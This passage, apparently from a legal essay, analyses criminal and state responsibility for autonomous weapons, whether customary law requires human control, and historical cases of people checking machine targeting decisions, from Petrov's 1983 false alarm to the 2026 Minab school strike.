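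Another problem arises when an operator watches the weapon and fails to stop it. Suppose the operator recognised the drilling lorry on a screen and had time to abort the strike. Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a similar case, in which a weapon programmed to hit tanks goes for a bus full of civilians. Whether doing nothing counts as committing the crime may again depend on the treaty. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), liability for failing to act seems to apply only to crimes defined by a result. Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute punishes the conduct of directing an attack. The Statute's drafters also dropped a general provision on omissions because they could not agree on its requirements. A prosecutor may therefore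 find it hard to convict the operator at the ICC, even though armies put people in that role to prevent such strikes.

### Superior officers

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally responsible if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The Yugoslavia tribunal set out the customary test in the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia. The superior must have had effective control over the perpetrators, known or had reason to know about the crime, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within the superior's power.

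Command responsibility requires less knowledge than liability for committing the crime itself. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander need only have been in a position where they "should have known" about the crime. Some lawyers therefore see command responsibility as a way to close the accountability gap for autonomous weapons. For example, a colonel whose job included reading test reports could not escape responsibility by avoiding them.

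Command responsibility lowers the standard of fault for a superior, but it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime under the usual standard. If the colonel's subordinate is the commander who relied on good test results, there is no crime for the colonel to prevent or punish. If the subordinate is the commander who ignored the report, the colonel may be liable in a court that accepts recklessness, but probably not at the ICC, where the subordinate would be acquitted.

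Some lawyers have tried to avoid this by treating the weapon as the subordinate. Ford points out that the tribunals have accepted control over a unit without requiring prosecutors to name its members, but he does not think a machine is a subordinate within the meaning of the treaties. Unlike a weapon, the members of a unit can form an intention and face punishment. If a weapon disobeyed the commander, that would also be evidence that the commander lacked effective control.

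The doctrine may be more useful after an accident. Once the colonel learns that the weapon mistook a drilling lorry for a gun, the next such strike is foreseeable. If the colonel lets other officers keep using the weapon over farmland without new tests or restrictions, he or she has notice of any reckless use that follows. Bo and colleagues describe an argument that commanders should even keep up with technical developments, so that one who knew of a more accurate software version and failed to install it could be negligent.

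### Engineers and officials who approve the weapon

According to Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians could certainly be criminally liable. Most failures are less clear-cut. The destruction of the drilling lorry may have resulted from the work of several contractors: one collected too few pictures of farm machinery for the dataset, another labelled them badly, and a third chose the confidence threshold. Prosecutors would struggle to trace the strike to any one of them.

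Engineers are also hard to hold liable for war crimes, because a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict and engineers often finish their work before the conflict begins. Ford reports that the legal scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack found no international case that held someone liable for war crimes based on acts committed before the war started. Engineers who update the software during the war are easier to connect to it.

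The most plausible charge against the engineer would usually be aiding and abetting, which requires an underlying crime by someone else. Under the Rome Statute, the engineer must also have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" that crime, which will rarely be true of someone who was merely careless. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only knowledge that the assistance would help someone commit a crime.

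Oddly, an engineer who conceals the one-in-five error rate from the army has not helped anyone to commit a crime, because the deceived commander launches in good faith and commits none. Prosecutors would have to argue that the engineer used the commander as an innocent instrument, which requires proof that the engineer intended the attack on civilians or was practically certain of it. National laws on fraud or manslaughter may be more useful.

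An official who approves a weapon despite terrible test results is closer to the decision to use it. Gaeta has suggested that if the duty to review weapons also binds the individuals involved, they could be criminally responsible for a serious failure to perform it. Few officials are likely to be charged, because the duty, as written, is addressed to states. Holding the state responsible for a defective review is more realistic, especially as the official's conduct counts as the state's.

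Boutin thinks criminal liability for developers who did not mean to break the law "would likely amount to scapegoating" and prefers civil liability under domestic law. That makes sense when someone has labelled a photograph badly, but it is less satisfying when an engineer has hidden the error rate, since a company can insure itself against damages.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold the maker or user of a machine responsible because they can control it and predict what it will do. Matthias argued that if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, nobody may have enough control over its behaviour to deserve the blame.

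In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to war. He considered three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. The programmers could not have predicted what the weapon would choose, and may have warned the army that it could make mistakes. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

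This argument is strongest for weapons far more independent than the one in the farmland case, where the commander chose the type of target, the area and the duration. Even in that case, a smaller gap remains. The driver is dead, but the commander acted reasonably and, on the American view, the state may not have violated any rule.

One reply is that every weapon leaves this gap. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller pointed out in 2023 that a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank is not a war criminal, and neither is someone who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. He concluded that autonomous weapons make the problem worse only if they leave more deaths without a culprit than human soldiers do. He expected the weapons to identify targets more accurately, so he thought the number of such deaths might fall.

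Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that it is difficult to compare humans with autonomous weapons. Armies publish little about how often soldiers hit the wrong target, and a weapon's score on test data may not hold on a different battlefield. People also label the data, set the thresholds and act on the results, which makes many mistakes partly human and partly mechanical. Each person involved in choosing a target can believe that someone else was to blame. We should not accept that wartime accidents must go without a remedy just because they often have.

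Heller is right that the death of one driver does not show a special problem with autonomous weapons, since a human gunner might have made the same mistake. But Bo makes the better argument about what to do next, because an army can correct a flaw in a dataset and should have to explain why if it does not.

Another reply is that the gap closes if we treat activation as the decision to attack, much as the ICRC does. The strike is then the act of the person who activated the weapon, but that does not make them guilty, because a court must still ask what they knew and intended at that moment. The commander who ignored the report acted recklessly by activating the weapon, while the commander who relied on good tests made a reasonable decision that ended badly. The reply works best for weapons under tight limits, because their users know more at activation.

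Bo expects criminal law to move towards punishing people who fail to supervise a weapon or who take foreseeable risks. When she wrote in May 2025, there had been no war-crimes prosecutions over autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting, so no court had tested this. After some civilian aviation accidents, investigators and the public still blamed the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. A military court might likewise convict the last person to touch the controls, even if the real mistake was made in testing the weapon.

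The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes a system of "war torts", under which states would have to pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the act was lawful. The driver's family would not need to prove that the commander was reckless or the software defective. The state would pay because its weapon killed the driver, much as states are already liable without fault for damage their space objects cause on the ground.

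This would deal with much of the practical problem by compensating people whom the present law leaves with nothing and giving armies a financial reason to improve their weapons. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone to bear moral responsibility for the death, and a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war. States would also have to consent, and governments that insist an accident is not a violation are unlikely to agree to pay for every accident.

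## Is the principle customary law?

The answer differs for each of the three claims. Customary law already makes states, and sometimes individuals, answer for what their weapons do. It probably also requires someone to judge, before switching on an autonomous weapon, whether using it would be lawful. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and for decades armed forces have openly used weapons that fire without such approval.

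### How lawyers prove a custom

Most lawyers follow the method in the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). They look for evidence of a general practice and evidence of *opinio juris*. Practice includes what armed forces do, as well as orders, manuals, legislation, court judgments and diplomatic statements. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but there is no minimum period.

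Silence can also be evidence that a government accepts a practice as lawful, but only if the government knew that others were following the practice and had some reason to react. Silence about the use of a secret weapon is therefore not evidence of acceptance.

The Commission pays particular attention to specially affected states, those most involved in an activity or most likely to feel the effects of a rule. For autonomous weapons, these include the countries that build them. Human Rights Watch (2024) named China, India, Iran, Israel and Turkey as heavy investors in military AI, and the United States and Russia clearly belong on the list too. But the Commission warned against equating "specially affected" with "powerful". Countries where armies use these weapons have at least as much at stake. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026)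 mentioned alarm about their use in Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East.

A General Assembly resolution can be evidence of a customary rule, depending on its wording, the size of the majority and the reasons governments gave for their votes, but it cannot create one by itself.

A customary rule does not bind a "persistent objector", a state that clearly objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting since. The objection exempts only that state, so a few opponents cannot prevent a rule that nearly all other states accept. But if the opponents include most of the states that use a weapon, the practice may not be general enough for a rule to form.

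The Commission also allows some deduction. If a general rule is already customary, lawyers can work out what it implies in a new situation without proving new practice. For example, they could conclude that the rule of distinction applies to drones without first showing decades of practice with drone strikes.

### The Red Cross study

In 2005 the ICRC published a study of customary IHL by Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck. It sets out 161 rules, several of which are relevant to autonomous weapons.

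| Rule | What it requires | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | Distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives | The parties to the conflict |
| 14 | Launch no attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Nobody in particular |
| 16 | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives | Each party to the conflict |
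| 18 | Do everything feasible to assess whether an attack would be disproportionate | Each party to the conflict |
| 19 | Do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Each party to the conflict |
| 149 | Answer for violations attributable to the state | States |
| 151 | Answer for war crimes they commit | Individuals |
| 153 | Answer for subordinates' war crimes that they should have prevented or punished | Commanders and other superiors |

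None of these rules requires a human to make the decision to attack. Rule 19 is headed "Control during the execution of attacks", but "control" here means the ability to call off an attack. Only the rules on criminal responsibility explicitly mention people.

The wording of customary law weakens one of the better arguments for the judgement claim. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests that the planners are human. The customary versions of the same duties address "each party to the conflict", which is a state or an armed group. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the Protocol, so only the customary versions bind them.

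Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck finished their study years before governments began debating autonomous weapons, so its lack of a rule on human decision-makers does not mean that states had rejected one. The study is also not law itself. The United States complained in 2006 that the study relied too much on military manuals and other documents and gave too little weight to what experienced armed forces do. That criticism would apply even more strongly to any attempt to prove a new rule from speeches in Geneva.

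### The responsibility claim

The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare made each state party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and Additional Protocol I repeated the rule. The rule does not depend on the kind of weapon, so lawyers can deduce that it applies to autonomous weapons.

Recent statements support this. In 2023, the United States and six allies submitted draft articles to the GGE that would forbid any autonomous weapon designed to conduct strikes for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. The United States opposes a binding treaty, so it had little reason to accept legal limits that it did not think already existed.

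The claim relies on rules that courts have applied to many other weapons, so it does not need a custom of its own. If it did, the fact that no court has yet applied these rules to an AI-enabled weapon would be a serious gap. Custom gives less support to the view that a particular person must be to blame for every wrongful death.

### Human judgement in national policies

The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

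In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States said that the "appropriate" level of human judgement can vary between weapons, between kinds of war and even between the functions of a single weapon. Less human involvement may be better when a gun has to stop an incoming missile, because the machine is faster and more accurate than a gunner. The United States also avoids the phrase "meaningful human control", arguing that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, by reflexively approving whatever the computer recommends.

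The directive is clear evidence of practice but weaker evidence of *opinio juris*. One of its purposes is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", including accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces. An army has good reasons to prevent such attacks whatever the law requires. The department can also revise the directive without considering whether custom has changed.

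Other governments have set different limits. The British defence ministry wrote in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partially autonomous ones that remain within a human chain of command. China told the GGE in 2022 that unacceptable weapons have five features, one of which is that nobody can stop them after activation. A weapon that chose all its own targets would therefore fall outside that category if a person could still stop it.

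All four countries want people to be involved in some way, but they disagree about when, how closely and for which weapons. A customary rule can contain only what their practices have in common, which is fairly little: people decide to use the weapon, and they need some basis for expecting it to do what they intend.

### What Russia and Turkey put on record

Officials came closer to legal language at the Review Conference's Preparatory Committee in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the US delegate praised the GGE for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance with IHL". "Necessity" is a stronger word than "appropriate", and the United States has resisted new obligations. France's delegate said the report reaffirmed that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, and Italy's delegate said they exercise it directly or indirectly.

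Russia's delegate called human control "an important element" in ensuring that these weapons comply with IHL, but added that its "specific forms and methods" should be left to states. Russia therefore accepts that people should have some control, which is useful evidence from a government that sees no convincing case for new restrictions. But leaving the forms and methods to states removes much of the principle's content, because Moscow could treat careful programming at the factory as human control and deny that any other state had grounds to complain.

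A duty can bind states and still leave them some choice. For instance, armies choose which precautions are feasible, but a court can find that they chose badly. If Russia means that kind of discretion, its statement is compatible with a customary rule. If it means that each government is the only judge of its own methods, there is no common standard on which to base a rule. The delegate did not say which, so the statement supports at most a general requirement of human control.

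Turkey's reservation was more precise. On 4 September 2026, hours before the GGE adopted the 2026 elements, its delegate explained the terms on which Turkey would join the consensus, according to a United Nations transcript:

- Where the text uses "must", it reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. The delegate noted that Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I.
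- Turkey's acceptance is not an acknowledgement that the text reflects "settled rules of customary international law" that bind states regardless of the treaties they have joined.
- References to control and human judgement do not create new standards beyond existing IHL.

The delegate asked for the statement to go on record, and the Chair agreed. Nobody can now cite the consensus as proof that Turkey regards the text as custom. Since Turkey is a major producer of armed drones, its view is also relevant to whether the specially affected states accept a rule.

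The reservation weakens the consensus as evidence more generally. A diplomat who joins a consensus may mean only that the text is tolerable. Turkey said so explicitly and called the elements a "technical reference". Panama, which wants a treaty, also told the United Nations meeting that the elements are "of course, not binding". Their agreement on this point is significant because the two governments disagree about almost everything else on the subject. Panama added that nobody may read the elements as weakening existing obligations.

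Turkey denied that this text proves that custom requires human judgement, but it left open whether custom does, and it accepted that existing IHL applies. This one statement does not make Turkey a persistent objector, because it did not identify and reject a customary rule. If such a rule began to form, Turkey would have to reject it clearly and keep doing so.

Deduction from existing customary rules supports the judgement claim better than these speeches do. Customary law requires each party to do everything feasible to verify its targets and to assess the likely harm to civilians. An army that launched an autonomous weapon without anyone having considered what it might hit could hardly claim to have done everything feasible. Someone must therefore make an informed judgement before using the weapon. This reasoning does not establish the ICRC's claim that a person must assess every possible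 strike in advance, because an army might answer that software did part of the assessment for it.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons, and its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a fourth on 29 October 2026.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
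| Resolution 79/62, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Resolution 80/57, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

These majorities are large and cover every region, but governments were voting mainly on what to do next. In 2023 they asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and write a report, and in 2024 they set up informal consultations in New York. In 2025 they urged the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 they called for negotiations on rules. The votes would be strong evidence of *opinio juris* if the Assembly had declared that the law requires a human decision.

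In the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, states affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons and reaffirmed that any weapon which cannot comply with IHL "must not be used". Those are statements of law. States also stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", which is a statement about what matters rather than what the law requires. They gave two reasons, responsibility and compliance with the law, so the sentence supports the responsibility claim and lends some weight to the judgement claim. It does not mention approval of individual strikes.

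The votes against also reveal little about custom, because a state can oppose a timetable or a negotiation without rejecting a legal rule. In 2023 the United States voted for the resolution in committee, as the German newspaper nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter* reported. By December 2025 it was voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. India opposed the 2023 resolution but neither opposed nor abstained on the one in 2025. Less than a year after its 2025 vote, the United States was speaking of the "necessity" of human judgement.

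China has abstained repeatedly. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described its position as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. An abstention is weak evidence of a state's view of the law, and weaker still when the government is deliberately ambiguous.

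Explanations of votes can be more informative than the totals. After voting for the 2023 resolution, Egypt's representative said that no algorithm should be "in full control" of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Egypt firmly opposed handing such decisions over completely, but its wording could still allow a weapon to choose among targets within limits that people have set.

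Regional groups have gone further in favour of human control. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué in February 2023. Caribbean Community states made a declaration that September, and West African states adopted the Freetown Communiqué in April 2024. All three groups called for a binding instrument, which raises the question of whether they think the rule they want already exists.

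### What a call for a new treaty implies

Governments' calls for a rule suggest that they don't already have one. In early September 2026, Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for African states, called for binding rules, according to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Fifty countries, including France, said on 22 October that it was urgent to establish human control over the use of force, which would be unnecessary if the law already guaranteed it. Campaigners also speak of a gap in the law. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch (2024) said that "explicit new international rules are needed".

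But governments also use treaties to write down law they think already exists. In the 1948 Genocide Convention, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law. A treaty can make such a rule more precise and add ways to enforce it. Austria's argument to the Preparatory Committee partly fits this pattern. Its delegate asked for "legal clarity" and warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the application of international law, which implies that there is already law to interpret.

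Both readings are plausible, and the better one depends on the claim. A treaty article on responsibility would mostly confirm existing law. An article requiring human judgement would confirm a general duty and make it much more precise, since governments now disagree about when the judgement must happen and how specific it must be. A requirement that a human approve every strike would be new. The ICRC holds both views, since it believes that IHL already requires human legal assessments and also wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

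The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Large majorities in the General Assembly had asked year after year for a convention banning their use. The judges saw this as a sign of what much of the world wanted and wrote of a "nascent *opinio juris*". But some states still relied on nuclear deterrence, and many had voted against the resolutions or abstained, so the judges did not find that customary law banned the weapons' use.

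The case for a customary rule on human control of autonomous weapons is helped by the fact that far fewer governments vote against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on these weapons than voted against its resolutions on nuclear weapons. But the Assembly declared in 1961 that using nuclear weapons violated the UN Charter, and it has never declared that using an autonomous weapon without human approval is unlawful. Despite the 1961 declaration, the International Court of Justice did not find a customary ban on using nuclear weapons in 1996, so resolutions that call for negotiations on autonomous weapons are unlikely to be enough to establish a customary rule now.

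Opponents of a treaty don't supply the missing evidence either. The United States says existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and it has proposed a five-year process to draft non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. By "existing law" it means the general rules on attacks, under which people may rely on a weapon's automatic functions. Supporters of a treaty mostly think the law needs to require a stronger human role, while its main opponents deny that the law requires one beyond those general rules. Very few governments on either side argue that existing law requires human approval for every strike.

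### Automatic defences and the final decision

Established military practice is the main obstacle to the final-decision claim. Phalanx, an American automatic gun for ships, entered service around 1980. Aegis, which guides missiles from warships, and Patriot, which defends areas on land against aircraft and missiles, followed within a few years. All three have modes in which they can select and engage targets once people have activated them. In a 2018 book, Paul Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such defensive weapons.

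The United States told the Secretary-General that states have for decades used computers and weapons that select and engage targets "without legal controversy", and that this practice confirms that IHL allows their use. It counted homing missiles that find their target after launch among these weapons. It also suggested that IHL may encourage such weapons when they are more accurate than the alternatives.

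This is a good argument under the Commission's test for silence. Manufacturers advertise these weapons and navies sail with them into foreign ports, so other governments have had ample opportunity to protest. If a customary rule required a person to approve each shot, every navy whose weapons have an automatic mode would be preparing to break it, and we would expect someone to have complained.

However, the silence covers only weapons that governments had seen. Most of these defend a ship or a base against missiles and aircraft and operate for short periods, and an operator can usually switch them off. A government that never objected to Phalanx has not, by its silence, accepted a drone that searches a city for people. The United States treats the two differently. Under Directive 3000.09, certain supervised defensive weapons can skip a review by senior officials, but only if they select equipment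 and not people as targets.

Offensive weapons provide less evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. Israel sold the Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, to China in the 1990s. When the United States objected in 2004 to Israel's work on those weapons, it complained that Israel was helping to arm China. Although Washington had every reason to find fault with the sale, it did not argue that the lack of human approval for the Harpy's targets made the weapon unlawful.

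Reports from current wars add little evidence so far. The Times of Israel reported that Russia had used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, while experts cited by IBTimes UK said there was no evidence yet that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) cites activists who said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few places. While the facts are disputed, other governments can't accept or reject the practice. If a government openly admitted to using such drones against people, other states' reactions would be some of the most useful evidence available.

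A narrower rule might therefore develop, requiring a person to approve any attack aimed at people. Automatic missile defences would not contradict it. Anti-personnel mines would, since they kill whoever steps on them, but most states have now banned them by treaty. The difficulty is showing *opinio juris*, the belief among states that the law requires such approval. States banned the mines mainly because they harm civilians, and states that want a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons generally call for a new rule.

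### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have come closer to promising that a person will make the final decision for nuclear weapons than for any other weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither the commitment with Britain and France nor the 2024 statement.

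When the General Assembly tried to make this a general demand, the same Western governments voted against it. The resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, demands human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including systems that use AI. The First Committee approved it in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against.

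Britain, France and the United States had promised human involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons, whereas the Assembly demanded oversight of whole systems, which also carry messages and process data. Their votes suggest that they prefer to define the commitment themselves, not that they want computers to launch missiles. The United States had made a similar choice in 2023. The first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments open to other states, included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that dozens of states endorsed that November omitted it.

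A state's public promise can bind it if the state intends to create a legal obligation, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about French statements on nuclear testing. The nuclear launch commitments seem more like policy. A new American president can replace a posture review, and neither Biden nor Xi claimed to be stating a rule of law. In December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

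Even for nuclear weapons, the evidence for a customary rule is weak. The practice may well be general, since no government has announced that it would let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. But governments have an overwhelming practical reason to keep that decision, so their restraint does not show that they think the law requires it. Nuclear practice is also a poor guide to other weapons. A leader may have only minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, but that is a single decision of enormous importance, whereas the crew of a warship under attack may have only seconds to stop each of dozens of missiles.

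### How far each claim has become law

| Claim | Standing as customary law | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Well established | A court holds a state responsible for a target chosen by AI | States accept the defence that nobody was responsible because the software chose |
| Judgement | Probably law in a minimal form: someone must make an informed judgement before use. The ICRC's stricter version is unproven | Military manuals that present human assessment of each attack as a legal duty; protests against attacks that nobody had assessed | Major users openly leave legal assessments to software, and other states do not object |
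| Final decision | Not law, and long practice contradicts it | States that now use automatic modes give them up and cite a legal duty; for a narrower rule on attacks against people, consistent approval of such attacks for legal reasons | Wider open use of autonomous weapons against people without protest |

Some of this evidence could appear during the GGE's new two-year mandate. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States proposed voluntary exchanges about how states implement their IHL obligations when they use autonomous weapons. India wanted a similar discussion of how states apply the elements and the Guiding Principles at home. If governments explained in those exchanges which human checks they regard as legally required and which they adopt by choice, lawyers would have the evidence of *opinio juris* they mostly lack now.

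A new treaty could also change the answer. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties, at present 65, can have the Secretary-General convene a conference to negotiate a protocol, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). A protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. But the International Law Commission recognises that a treaty rule can become custom if states outside the treaty also start to follow it as law. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay outside a treaty on human approval, so its rule might take a long time to become custom.

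## How well do people check a machine's judgement?

People catch some machine errors and miss many others. They tend to catch more when they have evidence other than the machine's output. The principle of human responsibility assumes that a person adds judgement to the decision, so these limits affect how much a requirement of human approval could achieve.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite network that watched for American missile launches. A satellite signalled a launch from an air force base in Montana, and the system then reported four more, according to Russia Matters. Petrov had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*.

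The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds, and the software that should have filtered out such reflections failed, RFE/RL reports. Petrov did not know this, and he could not check with radar, which would detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon. He judged the alarm false for reasons that the software did not take into account. The Soviet Union had rushed Oko into service, and he did not trust it, according to the historian Todd DePastino. He also reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles.

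The evidence for Petrov's reasons comes largely from interviews he gave years later. He told The Washington Post that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", and told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack, according to the National Security Archive. People who explain a famous decision long afterwards may remember it as more reasoned, or more instinctive, than it was.

Accounts also differ on how much depended on Petrov. DePastino describes a chain of reports that Petrov had to start, whereas Russia Matters says the alerts also went to the General Staff automatically. In either case, the Soviet leader would have had to approve a retaliatory strike. There is therefore better evidence that Petrov corrected a machine's mistake than that he alone prevented a war.

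### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system had correct data on the aircraft, which was climbing in a civilian air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the official inquiry found the crew had misinterpreted the data and concluded that the aircraft was descending towards them.

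The computer had added to the confusion by giving the airliner a new track number and reassigning the old one to a US Navy jet, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. When the captain asked about the old number, he got an accurate report that the aircraft was descending, but it was the Navy jet. Nearby, the captain of the USS Sides had correctly identified the airliner from its steady climb and lack of fighter radar emissions. He did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

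Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew overrode it. The inquiry's findings, as reported at the time, suggest that the crew instead misread accurate data. The captain of the Sides, by contrast, mistakenly deferred to a machine whose display he could not see.

The Pentagon disciplined nobody. It promised to modify the displays and to test operators' psychological fitness for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

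During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three crew members. These two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Fox News reported that a battery also tracked another American fighter by mistake, and that the fighter bombed the battery's radar.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, examined Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. The board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and found that the army had trained operators to trust the system, according to MIT Technology Review. It thought operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reported.

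An army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that operators had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles. The army had not maintained some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them, so they were less able to notice a mistake.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used Lavender, a decision-support system, to search large databases for suspected fighters in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew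 that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to check each name was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the important human judgement was choosing that threshold rather than checking each name. A lower threshold lets through more mistaken names, and a reviewer can remove them only with enough time and information to recognise them.

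### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to at least 168, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that satellite images show a wall between the school and the compound by 2016, and that the school had its own website.

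A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. The law of attack requires forces to do everything feasible to verify a target. The mission concluded that American forces had not done so, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry. They described a series of errors in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026):

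- One analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- The site, still classified as a military facility, went into the Maven Smart System, the targeting software made by the American company Palantir. It emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
- Preparing target lists had once taken staff hours. With Maven, much of that work took minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.
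- Some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why.
- The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

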